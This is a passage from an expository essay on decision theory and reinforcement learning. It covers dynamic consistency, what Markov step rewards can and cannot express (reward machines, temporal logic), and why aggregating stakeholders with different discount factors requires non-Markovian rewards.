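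She can also lose money. Suppose $Q$ is nothing and she would choose $A$ if someone simply offered her $A$ or $B$. Before the draw she pays a dollar to change her plan from $A$ to $B$. If the ball is white, she pays another dollar to change back. Whichever colour she draws, she ends up poorer than if she had kept to $A$. Gustafsson (2022) defends every axiom of expected-utility theory with arguments of this kind. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, argues that such arguments establish requirements only for people who want their dispositions to choose to stay stable over time and across situations. Machina's chooser avoids the loss anyway, because after drawing a white ball she still takes account of what an orange one would have brought, so she won't pay to change back.

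Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, made the general case for looking only ahead. He set it out again in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (1992), where he places three requirements on any rule for making choices:

1. The rule must cover every finite *decision tree*, meaning every possible branching series of choices and chance events.
2. It must recommend the same thing at a given point whether we treat that point as part of the original tree or as the start of a new one.
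3. If two trees make the same consequences available with the same probabilities, following the rule must lead to the same consequences in both.

Suppose that, in Raiffa's urn example, the rule recommends $A$ over $B$ in a direct choice. By the second requirement, it must also recommend $A$ after a white ball. By the third, it must recommend $A$ if the agent has to choose before the draw, since the available prospects are the same. None of this depends on $Q$, so $Q$ can't affect the ranking. In general, Hammond's requirements imply that the choices reveal a transitive ranking that is *separable across events*, meaning that the ranking of prospects if an event occurs doesn't depend on what would have happened if it hadn't. With a further assumption of continuity, the requirements imply expected-utility theory.

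Hammond thinks the second requirement is almost a tautology, because a person who has reached a point in the decision tree faces only the part that remains. He doesn't see why a different recommendation made earlier should still bind that person.

Bradley and Stefánsson divide the argument differently, which makes it easier to see where Machina disagrees. In their terms, *Consequentialism* is the principle that a choice should depend only on what could happen later, and *Reduction* is the principle that people should rank plans as they rank the overall prospects those plans give them. Someone who accepts both principles, and whose preferences aren't separable across events, will plan one thing and then do another if she chooses myopically. Machina rejects only Consequentialism, so the mother in his example still ranks plans by the chances they give her children and still does what she planned.

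If outcomes that never occurred can still matter to a choice, the choice is harder to judge and to plan. Two women with the same tastes may have drawn the same white ball and face the same options, yet it may be right for one to choose $A$ and the other $B$, because an orange ball would have brought one of them a million dollars and the other nothing. Anyone judging their choices has to find out what each woman would have received if she had drawn an orange ball. Machina's chooser also can't solve the last decision first and work backwards, as a sophisticated chooser does, without taking the rest of the decision tree into account.

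It also isn't obvious where the tree should begin. If the boy lost last week's toss too, should his mother count the chance he had then? Deciding to keep past risks in the calculation doesn't settle how many of them to keep. *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility* describes Machina's method as deriving later preferences from earlier ones, so that the two always agree. Consistency this easy to achieve also does little to recommend the method, because a man with a foolish plan would carry it out just as faithfully.

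Hammond has another way of accommodating the mother. He says that if a past resolution matters ethically, we should include it among the consequences, together with whether the person honoured it. "The girl gets the treat after winning the toss" and "the boy gets the treat after losing it" are then different outcomes, and the mother can prefer the first without violating any of Hammond's requirements. He admits that his principle becomes a tautology if we can add anything to the consequences, but he would rather argue about which consequences matter. Treating "dessert after a main course" as a separate dish raised the same problem, and the same remedy helps here. We should describe outcomes in a way that still allows some possible preferences to violate the requirements. An evaluator needs to know about the toss on either account.

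### What happened earlier and what might have happened

Separability across events differs from separability over time because it concerns outcomes that never happened, like the boy's victory, rather than past events that did, like the lasagne on the diner's table. The two are easy to confuse because both let us judge part of a problem without looking at the rest, and because the boy's chance of winning is already in the past when his mother hands over the treat.

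A person's preferences can meet either condition without meeting the other. The diner in the earlier example values a main course followed by dessert at 20, the reverse order at 10, and a main course alone at 7. If she starts with the main course, there is a 1 in 4 chance that the kitchen will run out of dessert. That plan is worth $0.75 \times 20 + 0.25 \times 7 = 16.75$ to her, so she prefers it to having dessert first. Her preferences satisfy expected-utility theory because she weighs each possible evening by its probability. But the value she places on dessert depends on what she has already eaten, so her preferences aren't separable over time.

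Hammond's theorem gives him no reason to object to the diner. In his decision trees, the consequence at the end of each path includes the whole history of relevant consequences on that path. So for a diner who has finished her lasagne, "what can still happen" includes a complete meal of lasagne followed by cake. Even if Hammond is right that rational preferences are separable across events, it doesn't follow that a sum of step scores can represent them.

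Suppose a man gambles once a month. He gives each month's gamble a value that depends only on its own odds and prizes, then adds up the values, so his preferences over series of gambles are separable over time. But he may value certainty within a month so highly that he makes the usual choices in the Allais paradox, in which case his preferences aren't separable across events. Machina's argument would help to defend him, but not someone whose enjoyment of March depends on what happened in February.

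### Comparing choices with a plan

An evaluator who sees the mother toss a coin at four o'clock and refuse to toss one a minute later can't tell from those two decisions whether the mother is being inconsistent. The evaluator has to ask what the mother planned to do in each case that might arise. If she planned to toss once and give the treat to the winner, both decisions follow her plan. Tom planned to wait for the £130, so if he takes the £100 in week 10, he breaks his plan without having learned anything new.

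The evaluator has to identify a person's plan from something other than his choices. Lotito mentions a weaker notion of consistency on which a person is consistent whatever he does, since any series of choices fits some plan. Tom could always say that he had meant to take the £100 from the start. The evaluator should therefore ask him in week 0 what he plans to do, or find other evidence of what he intended.

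Someone can keep to a plan, however, without getting what he most wanted. The sophisticated drug-taker plans to abstain and does, so he is consistent, but he gets only his second choice. To discover this, an evaluator would have to ask which trajectory he would have chosen if he could have relied on himself to stop.

When a person's rankings conflict over time, the evaluator also has to decide which one to use. Strotz doubted that appealing to what the consumer wants could settle this, because he thought of a person over time as many people. He compared them to brothers, the oldest of whom controls an estate until he dies and the next one takes over. In practice, he would let people commit themselves to plans that begin a couple of years from now, because he trusted their judgement about dates that weren't close. The same reasoning favours Tom's answer in week 0 over his answer in week 9,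 though ten weeks is much less than a couple of years.

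## What step rewards can express, and what memory adds

An evaluator who knows which trajectories someone prefers may want to turn that ranking into a reward for each step. People who train programs by reinforcement learning routinely have to do this, because the programs learn from the rewards. Debreu's theorem doesn't quite cover their situation, because some combinations of events are impossible. For example, a robot that has just gone through a door can't still be on the side it started from. The robot also follows a rule for choosing actions, so its trainers may care about that rule as well as about individual trajectories.

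### Three ways to state a task

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who knows what she wants, and a learning program, Bob, that pursues whatever reward she gives it. They take the states, the actions, the discount factor and the way one state leads to another as fixed. A *policy* is a rule that names an action for every state. Alice can then state her task in three ways:

1. She can divide the policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The rewards must give all the acceptable policies the same total, and every other policy a lower one.
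2. She can rank the policies, leaving some pairs unranked if she likes. The totals must follow her ranking.
3. She can rank trajectories of some fixed length in the same way.

For each of these, Abel and colleagues prove that there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward captures. Their main example has two states and two actions. Suppose a radio station broadcasts one programme every morning and one every evening, each either jazz or folk. The state is the time of day. The owner wants one slot for jazz and one for folk, in either order, so two of the four possible policies are acceptable.

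Let $J_m$ and $J_e$ be the rewards for jazz in the morning and evening, and $F_m$ and $F_e$ the rewards for folk. The two acceptable policies earn $J_m + F_e$ and $F_m + J_e$ a day. Jazz all day earns $J_m + J_e$, and folk all day earns $F_m + F_e$. The acceptable pair and the unacceptable pair have the same combined total, so the rewards can't put both acceptable policies above both of the others. The same is true for the diner who wants one main course and one dessert in either order. Discounting the evening makes no difference, because each pair contains the same two evening rewards.

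A similar problem arises when a robot should always move in the same direction across a grid, but any of the four directions will do. If the state is just the robot's position, it doesn't show which way the robot has been moving. Abel and colleagues report that no Markov reward then makes all four straight-line policies optimal and every other policy worse.

Alice can express more with step rewards if she relaxes her standard. Suppose the station's owner accepts anything except folk all day. If the three acceptable policies must earn the same amount, folk all day will earn that amount too. But if they only have to earn more than folk all day, Alice can assign a reward of 1 to jazz and 0 to folk. Jazz all day then earns 2, the mixed days earn 1 and folk all day earns 0. These rewards are good enough for catching bad days but not for comparing two stations, because they rate jazz all day above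 a mixed day, a preference the owner never stated.

Abel and colleagues also describe another kind of preference that step rewards can't express. A firm might want a driver who takes the motorway and who would drive carefully on the back road if she ever took it. A driver who takes the motorway but would speed on the back road earns the same rewards, because she never takes the back road. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assuming that people rank policies only by the histories they produce. The firm's preference may be sensible, but judging the whole trajectory wouldn't show whether it was satisfied either.

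Abel and colleagues tested how common inexpressible tasks are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, with 200 sets for each setting. Most of the environments had four states and three actions, which allow 81 policies. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and that share fell as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Inexpressible tasks therefore aren't limited to a few contrived cases. But random sets of policies aren't much like the things people want, so these results are weak evidence of how often a real preference would be inexpressible.

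Abel and colleagues' algorithm for designing rewards is more useful to an evaluator. It compares the acceptable policies with those that differ from them in a single action, sets up the inequalities that the rewards must satisfy, and either solves them or finds that no solution exists. Alice has to know the environment in detail to use it. Abel and colleagues also show that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

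### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues start from a person's preferences among histories, and among gambles whose prizes are histories, without fixing an environment in advance. They assume the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms: she can compare any two gambles; her preferences are transitive; mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't change which she prefers; and if $B$ ranks between $A$ and $C$, some gamble between $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$. These axioms give her a utility $u$ for every history, but obtaining a Markov reward requires one more, *temporal γ-indifference*.

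Let $t$ be a single step, and let $t \cdot A$ be $A$ with that step put in front. The axiom requires that for all $A$, $B$ and $t$

$$\frac{1}{\gamma(t)+1}(t\cdot A) + \frac{\gamma(t)}{\gamma(t)+1}B \;\sim\; \frac{1}{\gamma(t)+1}(t\cdot B) + \frac{\gamma(t)}{\gamma(t)+1}A$$

where $\sim$ means "is exactly as good as" and the fractions are probabilities. When $\gamma(t) = 1$, a fair coin decides between $A$ and $B$, and the extra step has to come before one of them. She must not care which one it delays. For other values of $\gamma(t)$ the axiom is easier to read in terms of utilities:

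$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

So putting the same step in front of two histories can shrink the difference between them, by a factor that depends only on the step. It can't reverse their order or create a difference where there was none. Bowling and colleagues prove that a person's preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there is a Markov reward $r$ such that

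$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

with the empty history worth 0. Every step may have its own discount factor between 0 and 1, so this allows more preferences than the usual formula with a single $\gamma$.

Suppose the diner who is satisfied only by a main course followed by a dessert would be equally disappointed by a main course alone and a dessert alone. If $A$ is the dessert and $B$ the main course, then $u(A) - u(B) = 0$. According to the axiom, the difference is still 0 when a main course is added before each, whatever the discount factor. But she prefers a main course followed by a dessert to two main courses, so no Markov reward represents her preferences.

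The comparison between single courses matters because variable discount factors can reproduce the diner's answers if we ask her only about the four two-course meals. We can give a main course a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 1, and a dessert a reward of 2 and a discount factor of 0, so that nothing after a dessert counts. Main–dessert is then worth $1 + 2 = 3$, main–main is worth $1 + 1 = 2$, and the two meals that start with dessert are worth 2 each. A sum of fixed scores for each position couldn't reproduce her answers, but the discount factor can because in effect it records that dessert has already come. However, these rewards also make a dessert alone worth 2 and a main course alone worth 1, although the diner finds them equally disappointing.

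Even variable discount factors can't represent the preferences of the diner who wants one main course and one dessert, in either order. After a main course she prefers a dessert to a second main course, so by the axiom she must prefer a dessert alone to a main course alone. But after a dessert she prefers a main course to a second dessert, which implies the opposite.

### Several aims, risk and keeping options open

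A Markov reward can always make a given policy the best one, provided the policy chooses a definite action in each state based on that state alone. But programs seldom find the best policy in a complicated environment, so Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* that a useful reward should also rank the policies a program might actually find. They apply this standard to three kinds of preference, with a fixed discount factor.

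Suppose a student wants to learn both the guitar and Spanish, and judges her progress by whichever she has practised less. If she divides ten evenings equally, her progress is 5, but if she spends them all on guitar, it is 0. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can express a ranking based on several aims only if a fixed weighted sum of the aims gives the same ranking. No weighted sum gives the student's ranking, because with equal weights every division of the ten evenings scores the same, and with unequal weights she scores highest by practising only one skill. To decide what to practise tonight, she needs to know how she spent the earlier evenings. The theorem also implies that, apart from some degenerate cases, a single Markov reward cannot express strict priority for one aim over another, or the goal of pursuing one aim once another has reached a minimum level.

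Their theorem about risk is that if $\gamma$ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all infinite trajectories in the same order, then the rewards' totals are related by $G_1 = b\,G_2 + a$ for some constants $a$ and $b > 0$. The standard way to represent dislike of risk is to rescale the total so that doubling it makes it less than twice as good. The theorem rules out this rescaling for Markov rewards.

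For example, suppose a woman values her final savings, measured in thousands of pounds, by their square root. She can have £4,000 for certain or an even chance of £10,000 or nothing. If she has no savings, the certain sum is worth $\sqrt{4} = 2$ to her and the gamble is worth $0.5\sqrt{10} \approx 1.58$, so she should take the certain sum. If she has £100,000, her final savings are worth $\sqrt{104} \approx 10.20$ with the certain sum and $0.5\sqrt{100} + 0.5\sqrt{110} \approx 10.24$ on average with the gamble, so she should gamble. The right choice depends on her existing savings, which a Markov reward can take into account if the state includes her bank balance. Skalse and Abate make a similar point about tree-shaped environments, where only one path leads to each state. There one can transform the totals in any way, since the state already shows the whole history.

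The third kind of preference is about what a person could have done. Skalse and Abate call such tasks *modal* and give the example of always being able to return to the starting state. Two women might spend a year abroad in exactly the same way, except that the border closes halfway through in the country where one of them is staying. If both wanted to be free to go home at any time, only one got what she wanted. For any particular environment, a designer can write an ordinary reward by listing the states from which there is a way back. But no ordinary reward expresses the task in every environment, unless the task didn't really depend on what was possible. Because the two women did the same things, an evaluator would need to know about the border, and a longer memory of their actions wouldn't help.

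### Writing the preference down

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to sentences. A reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences among policies that it and the other rewards together produce, so two different sets of rewards mean the same thing if they produce the same preferences. On this view, the theorems describe what a designer can express in one language for stating goals.

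Abel and Ho slightly overstate the 2021 result when they say informally that every finite environment has a task that no Markov reward can express. The theorem proves only that some environments have such tasks. An environment with one state and two buttons has no such task, because rewards can make either button better or both equally good, and there are no other preferences to express.

Temporal logic is a more expressive language. In 1996, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, in *Rewarding Behaviors*, pointed out that designers often want to reward behaviour that extends over time, although the standard model rewards only the current state. They proposed attaching the rewards to formulas about the past. *Representing Rewards with PLTL* describes a language for doing this, which adds two operators to ordinary logic. $\ominus f$ means that $f$ was true at the previous step. $f \,\mathsf{S}\, g$,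 or "$f$ since $g$", means that $g$ was true at some point and $f$ has been true at every step after it. A man who made a resolution to give up smoking and has kept it satisfies

$$\neg\text{smokes} \;\mathsf{S}\; \text{resolves}$$

where $\neg$ means "not". The diner who wants dessert last should get her reward when the following becomes true:

$$\text{dessert} \,\wedge\, \ominus(\text{true} \;\mathsf{S}\; \text{main})$$

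The part in brackets means only that there has been a main course at some point, since "true" holds at every step. The $\ominus$ requires the main course to come before the dessert. Bacchus and his co-authors also gave an algorithm that converts a problem with such rewards into an equivalent one with Markov rewards, by adding the necessary history to the states.

Klassen and colleagues mention a body of AI planning research that also uses such preferences to compare plans, including a 2009 article by Jorge Baier, Fahiem Bacchus and Sheila McIlraith on searching for plans with temporally extended preferences. A planning program works out a series of actions before anyone carries them out, so it can check a preference about order against the whole plan without putting a value on each action.

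Reward machines do the same job as the formulas but are easier to follow step by step. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines a reward machine as having a finite number of internal states, including a starting state. At each step, a *labelling function* identifies which of a list of relevant events have just occurred. These events determine the machine's next state, and its current state determines how it rewards the step. In one of the paper's examples, a robot should bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in a state for "no coffee yet" and changes state when the robot picks up the coffee. It then gives a reward of 1 if the robot reaches the office. If the robot steps on a decoration, the task ends with no reward.

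Klassen and colleagues propose a machine for the restaurant that pays 1 only if the diner eats dessert after the main course. Two internal states are enough, $u_0$ for "no main course yet" and $u_1$ for "main course eaten". A main course moves the machine from $u_0$ to $u_1$ and earns nothing. A dessert in $u_0$ earns nothing and changes nothing, while a dessert in $u_1$ earns 1 and stops the machine. The four meals then go as follows:

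| Meal | First course | Second course | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main–dessert | $u_0 \to u_1$, pays 0 | $u_1 \to$ stop, pays 1 | 1 |
| Main–main | $u_0 \to u_1$, pays 0 | $u_1 \to u_1$, pays 0 | 0 |
| Dessert–main | $u_0 \to u_0$, pays 0 | $u_0 \to u_1$, pays 0 | 0 |
| Dessert–dessert | $u_0 \to u_0$, pays 0 | $u_0 \to u_0$, pays 0 | 0 |

A dessert as the second course earns 1 in the first row and 0 in the last, because the machine is in a different state. Storing one fact is therefore enough to match a ranking that no sum of separate scores for the two courses could reproduce.

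Suppose the diner who began with dessert and went on to a main course now orders another dessert. The machine gives her a reward of 1, because it is in $u_1$ and that state doesn't record the early dessert. If she thinks dessert at the start ruins an evening, the machine needs a third state for evenings that began that way. Choosing the internal states therefore means deciding which differences in the past still matter, as defining the habit stock did in the models of spending.

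A reward machine has a finite number of states, so it can't express some preferences. According to Toro Icarte and colleagues, it can distinguish histories only by *regular expressions*, which are patterns such as "any number of courses, then a main course, then a dessert". It can't count without limit, so it can't, for example, give a reward whenever a woman has had exactly as many desserts as main courses over an open-ended series of dinners.

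A formula that is either true or false also gives a program little to learn from, since the program may try for a long time without satisfying it. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a version of temporal logic with degrees of satisfaction, so the program gets feedback along the way.

In *RLAF*, Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025) use an automaton only to rank whole trajectories. One of their scoring rules counts how many subgoals the program has completed in the right order and subtracts a little for its distance from the next one. Only the order of the scores matters, so nobody has to decide how many points a subgoal deserves. A second program then learns step rewards that fit the rankings. Alinejad and colleagues report that this often works better than reward machines with rewards chosen by hand. The method reverses the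 usual direction of step-by-step evaluation, because the step rewards are derived from judgements of whole trajectories.

### If the state records enough

The strongest objection is that the theorems show only that some state descriptions leave too much out, and nothing about step rewards themselves. A state description should include everything about the past that still matters. In chess, a player who has moved her king may no longer castle, even if the king is back on its original square, so we count the right to castle as part of the position, although the pieces don't show it. By the same standard, "main course eaten" belongs in the description of the table, and "jazz this morning" belongs in the radio station's evening state. The owner can then give a reward of 1 for an evening programme that differs from the morning's.

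This repair can express any utility function over fixed-length trajectories as a Markov reward. The designer treats the whole history so far as the state, gives no reward until the last step, and then gives a reward equal to the utility of the whole trajectory.

The objection is correct, and the people who proved the theorems accept most of it. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel and others showed in 2022 how to resolve examples like the radio station with a simple procedure for building richer states. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a problem with a reward machine is equivalent to an ordinary Markov decision process whose states combine the environment's state with the machine's. Abel and colleagues had deliberately taken the states as given, partly because the number of possible histories grows so fast that they doubted a program could reasonably learn from history-based rewards.

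So a sum of step rewards can represent a preference for dessert last, as long as the states record the main course. It still can't represent the self-torturer's preferences, because they form a loop. Nor can it represent the preference of the woman who wants to be free to go home, because her history doesn't show whether the border was open.

But anyone who makes this objection has to give up the idea that we can judge a decision from the decision and its immediate result alone. The evaluator must know which past events matter before she can put them in the state. She can't learn that the order of lasagne and cake matters from separate marks for each, however many she collects, so she has to ask the diner about whole meals. If she leaves out something important, the rewards will still add up to a total, and she won't be able to detect the omission from it. She may not be able to correct the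 mistake later if nobody kept a record of what she left out.

She must also be able to recognize the events, such as whether a large bowl of soup counts as a main course. If she keeps the record but the decision-maker doesn't have it, he may be unable to act on it. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore advise that an agent consider both the machine's state and the environment's.

The record can also grow very large. Suppose a woman goes either climbing or swimming every week and wants to have done each equally often by the end of the year. Besides the date, the state needs only the difference between the two counts, which can take 105 values. If her satisfaction could depend in any way on the order of her outings, the state would have to distinguish about 4.5 quadrillion possible years. Even with separate yes-or-no facts, the number of situations grows quickly. A man with twenty promises,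 each either kept or still open, can be in more than a million different situations. Judging how fairly a series of decisions treats several people can require a long memory for the same reason.

Finally, a reward paid at the last step isn't a verdict on the last decision. In the main–dessert meal the machine pays 1 for the dessert and nothing for the main course, although the evening depended equally on both. We could also pay the diner 0.5 when she eats a main course and the other 0.5 when dessert follows, and take the first 0.5 back if the evening ends without a dessert after it. The totals for all four meals stay the same:

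| Meal | Payments by the machine | Payments in halves | Drop in the best total still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main–dessert | 0, then 1 | 0.5, then 0.5 | 0, then 0 |
| Main–main | 0, then 0 | 0.5, then −0.5 | 0, then 1 |
| Dessert–main | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 1, then 0 |
| Dessert–dessert | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 1, then 0 |

Moving rewards around in this way is an example of *potential-based shaping*. Abel and Ho illustrate it with a runner training for a marathon, who encourages herself with a reward for any improvement on the previous day's time. She must also penalize herself for getting slower, or she could collect the most reward by slowing down and speeding up again. In their terms, the two sets of rewards for the meals mean the same thing, because they rank the meals alike. So we can't tell from either set how good it was to start with the main course.

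The last column is more informative. Before the first course, the diner can still get a total of 1. If she chooses dessert, the best she can get falls to 0, so that choice ruled out the evening she wanted, even though both sets of rewards give it 0. To work this out, an evaluator has to know what else the kitchen could have served and what would have followed. Reinforcement-learning programs often make a similar estimate of the total reward they can expect if they take a particular action now and then continue in a certain way. Even this method would find no mistake by a writer who never finishes her book, because no single hour with the newspaper prevents her from finishing it.

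## Combining stakeholders who discount the future differently

A woman's preference to be free to go home is hard to score step by step even when nobody else is involved. When each stakeholder's preference is a discounted sum of Markov rewards, an evaluator can score each preference step by step, but can still have difficulty combining them if the stakeholders have different discount factors.

### Work and play

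Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives an example with one decision a day. Suppose Nadia can either work or play. A day of play is worth 0.5 to her, with a discount factor of 0.5, because she cares mostly about today's fun. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9, because work pays off later anyway and doing it tomorrow is nearly as good as doing it today. To compare plans, she works out the total for each objective and adds the two:

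| Plan | Total from play | Total from work | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | $0.5/(1-0.5) = 1$ | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | $0.3/(1-0.9) = 3$ | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 | $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$ | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | $0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75$ | $0.9^2 \times 3 = 2.43$ | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for exactly one day. Today, play is worth 0.5 and work is worth only 0.3. But from today's perspective, playing tomorrow is worth 0.25 and working tomorrow is worth 0.27, and work's lead grows after that. So Nadia plays, intending to start work in the morning. In the morning, play is again worth 0.5 and work 0.3, so she plays again. If she makes a new choice every day, she will always play, which is the worst of the four plans.

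Tom, who planned to wait for £130 and then took £100, changed his mind because of how he discounted money. Neither of Nadia's objectives changes in this way. If only play counted, the best plan would always be to play every day, and if only work counted, it would always be to work every day. The two objectives could equally belong to two people who share a household robot, each with consistent preferences.

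Foreseeing her later choices wouldn't help Nadia. Today's choice has no effect on tomorrow's options, so playing today is better by 0.2 whatever she does later. A sophisticated chooser would therefore play every day too. An evaluator who checked Nadia's decisions one at a time, using each day's figures, would approve of them all.

### Why the group can't have a discount factor

Pitis proves that this problem isn't peculiar to adding up the totals. He considers stakeholders who each satisfy the axioms of expected-utility theory and are dynamically consistent, and asks for a combined ranking that meets four conditions:

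1. The combined ranking also satisfies the axioms of expected-utility theory.
2. It is dynamically consistent, so it ranks plans for tomorrow the same way today as it will tomorrow.
3. If every stakeholder is indifferent between two prospects, so is the combined ranking. This is *Pareto indifference*.
4. There is a combined ranking for any set of stakeholders, including ones with different discount factors, and each stakeholder's preferences can make a difference to it. These are the technical conditions.

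No combined ranking meets all four conditions if there are at least three policies to choose from, none of which is a mixture of the other two. The third condition doesn't require the group to prefer what everyone prefers, because Pitis wants the group to be able to give a sociopath's wishes negative weight.

The proof begins with a theorem by Harsanyi, which implies that under the first and third conditions the combined value must be a weighted sum of the stakeholders' values, with fixed weights. We can see what goes wrong by giving Nadia two choices about what she will do from tomorrow on.

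In the first, she will either play once and then always work, or work once and then always play. The total from play is 0.5 in both cases, since the first day of play is worth as much as all the later ones together. The total from work is 2.7 if she plays first and 0.3 if she works first, a difference of 2.4. Seen from today, that difference shrinks to $0.9 \times 2.4 = 2.16$. The choice affects only the total from work, so the combined difference shrinks by the same proportion, and Nadia's overall discount factor would have to be 0.9.

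In the second, she will either play once and then always work, or take a gamble with a 90 percent chance of always working and a 10 percent chance of always playing. The total from work is 2.7 in both cases. The total from play is 0.5 if she plays once and 0.1 on average if she gambles, a difference of 0.4, which shrinks to 0.2 when seen from today. By the same reasoning, her overall discount factor would have to be 0.5.

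The general argument has the same form. Suppose only stakeholder $i$ cares about the choice between two plans for tomorrow, and values one of them more by $D$. If $w_i$ is that stakeholder's weight, $\gamma_i$ their discount factor and $\gamma_\Sigma$ the group's, then

$$w_i\,\gamma_i\,D = \gamma_\Sigma\,w_i\,D$$

so $\gamma_\Sigma = \gamma_i$. The same holds for every stakeholder, which is impossible unless they all have the same discount factor. If they do, adding up their rewards step by step works perfectly well.

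The problem arises even when stakeholders want the same things. In an example from *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026), Alice and Bob receive identical rewards, but her discount factor is 2/3 and his is 1/3. The best joint strategy is still to wait for a certain number of steps before moving on, so whoever acts for them has to track how many steps have passed.

### Couples and committees

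Economists had found much the same conflict in households and committees. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, imagine a couple, Constantine and Patience, with daily discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8, who choose the option with the larger combined value. They can have 10 units of enjoyment each today or 15 each tomorrow. Today's option is worth $10 + 10 = 20$ and tomorrow's is worth $15 \times (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5$, so they take the 10. If both options are a day further off, the combined values are 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait. If each chose alone, Constantine would always take the 10 and Patience would always wait.

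The couple has a *present bias*, meaning that they are more impatient about choices in the near future. Jackson and Yariv prove that any weighted sum of the utilities of people with the same tastes and different discount factors has a present bias, because the patient members account for more and more of the total as the delay grows. If a large population's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group multiplies anything $t$ periods away by $1/(1+t)$, which has the same shape as Tom's formula. So a researcher who finds this pattern in a group's average choices can't conclude that anyone in the group is inconsistent.

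An obvious remedy is to give the group the average of its members' discount factors. But a group that does this may reject something that every member wants. The table below gives the values of three plans, each of which spreads some amount of enjoyment over three periods. It uses the extreme discount factors from Jackson and Yariv's own illustration:

| Discount factor | Plan A: 10, 10, 10 | Plan B: 11, 4, 16 | Plan C: 12, 4, 13 |
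|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 17 | 17.25 |
| 1 | 30 | 31 | 29 |

In a group of two people with discount factors of 0 and 1, both prefer B to A, but a planner who uses the average, 0.5, prefers A to B. Jackson and Yariv proved that any smooth collective utility function that is time consistent and respects unanimous preferences must use one member's discount factor and ignore everyone who discounts differently.

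Voting doesn't avoid the problem. If the table describes three voters, majorities prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C. The committee's preferences are cyclic, like the self-torturer's, even though no individual voter's preferences are.

### Letting the weights run down

Pitis's four conditions don't mention the past, but his proof compares today's combined ranking with tomorrow's as though the weights had to be the same. In other words, it assumes that how the group ranks its options doesn't depend on what has already happened. Pitis shows that the conflict disappears without this assumption. After each step, we multiply each objective's weight by its own discount factor and divide by the group's:

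$$w_i^{\text{new}} = w_i \times \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_\Sigma}$$

Suppose both of Nadia's objectives start with a weight of 1, and we choose 0.9 as the group's discount factor. Work keeps its weight of 1, while the weight of play falls to $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$ after one day. On the second day play is worth $0.56 \times 0.5 \approx 0.28$ against 0.3 for work, so Nadia works. On the third day play is worth 0.15. She follows the plan she made on the first day and has no reason to wish she had made a different one.

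The combined reward is non-Markovian, because the same day of play scores 0.5 at the start and 0.28 a day later. But the evaluator needs to remember only one number for each objective, not the whole history. In Nadia's case it needs only the time since the plan began, because the weights depend on nothing else when the discount factors are constant. So if she had worked on the first day by mistake, she should still work on the second. Pitis also allows discount factors that depend on what the person does, and then the numbers have to record more than the elapsed time.

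He leaves open how to choose $\gamma_\Sigma$, which he regards as a question of values. The choice does not affect what Nadia does, because it changes both weights in the same proportion.

Replying to Jackson and Yariv, Millner and Heal (2018) reach the same rule for groups of people in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*. They distinguish dynamic consistency from *time invariance*, which means ranking future plans the same way whatever the date. A weighted sum of the utilities of people with different discount factors can have either property but not both. Jackson and Yariv define time consistency to include time invariance, so their theorem doesn't rule out a group that sticks to its plans by letting its members' weights change. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) makes a related objection, that holding the weights constant and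 giving everyone the same fixed stream of consumption removes the main ways of resolving such conflicts.

Millner and Heal argue for changing weights by imagining identical twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune that a planner divides equally between them. Ten years later Ada, who is impatient, has spent much more of her share than Bertha. A time-invariant planner would ignore the past, treat the sisters as having equal claims, and give some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Most people would think this unfair to Bertha. A dynamically consistent planner still counts what Ada has already enjoyed, and so leaves Bertha's savings alone.

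Some evidence suggests that households behave like the second planner. Millner and Heal discuss a 2014 study by Adams and others in which a single fixed discount factor fitted household spending badly, while weights that changed according to the rule fitted it much better. The laboratory evidence is harder to interpret. Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, had people choose for groups whose members had different discount factors, and reported that three quarters showed a present bias and less than two percent were time consistent. But as Millner and Heal point out, the subjects never returned to a plan after its first period. Someone whose weights change according to the rule would give the same answers and then keep to her plan.

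### People who come later

Changing the weights disadvantages whoever is impatient. After ten days, the weight of play is about 0.3 percent of the weight of work. If Bob wants play and Alice wants work, and they share a robot, it practically ignores Bob by then. The robot is still following a plan that suited Bob when it began, because he arguably got his way on the first day, when it mattered most to him. But on the eleventh day, he cares as much about that day as he once cared about the first.

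Pitis takes this objection seriously, especially when the people affected later aren't the people who made the plan. Complete dynamic consistency puts the first decision-maker in charge forever. He therefore proposes *historical discounting*, which lets old weights fade and mixes in fresh ones at every step. In the simple case where preferences don't change and every objective starts with a weight of 1, the rule is

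$$w_i^{\text{new}} = \eta\left(w_i \times \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_\Sigma}\right) + (1-\eta)$$

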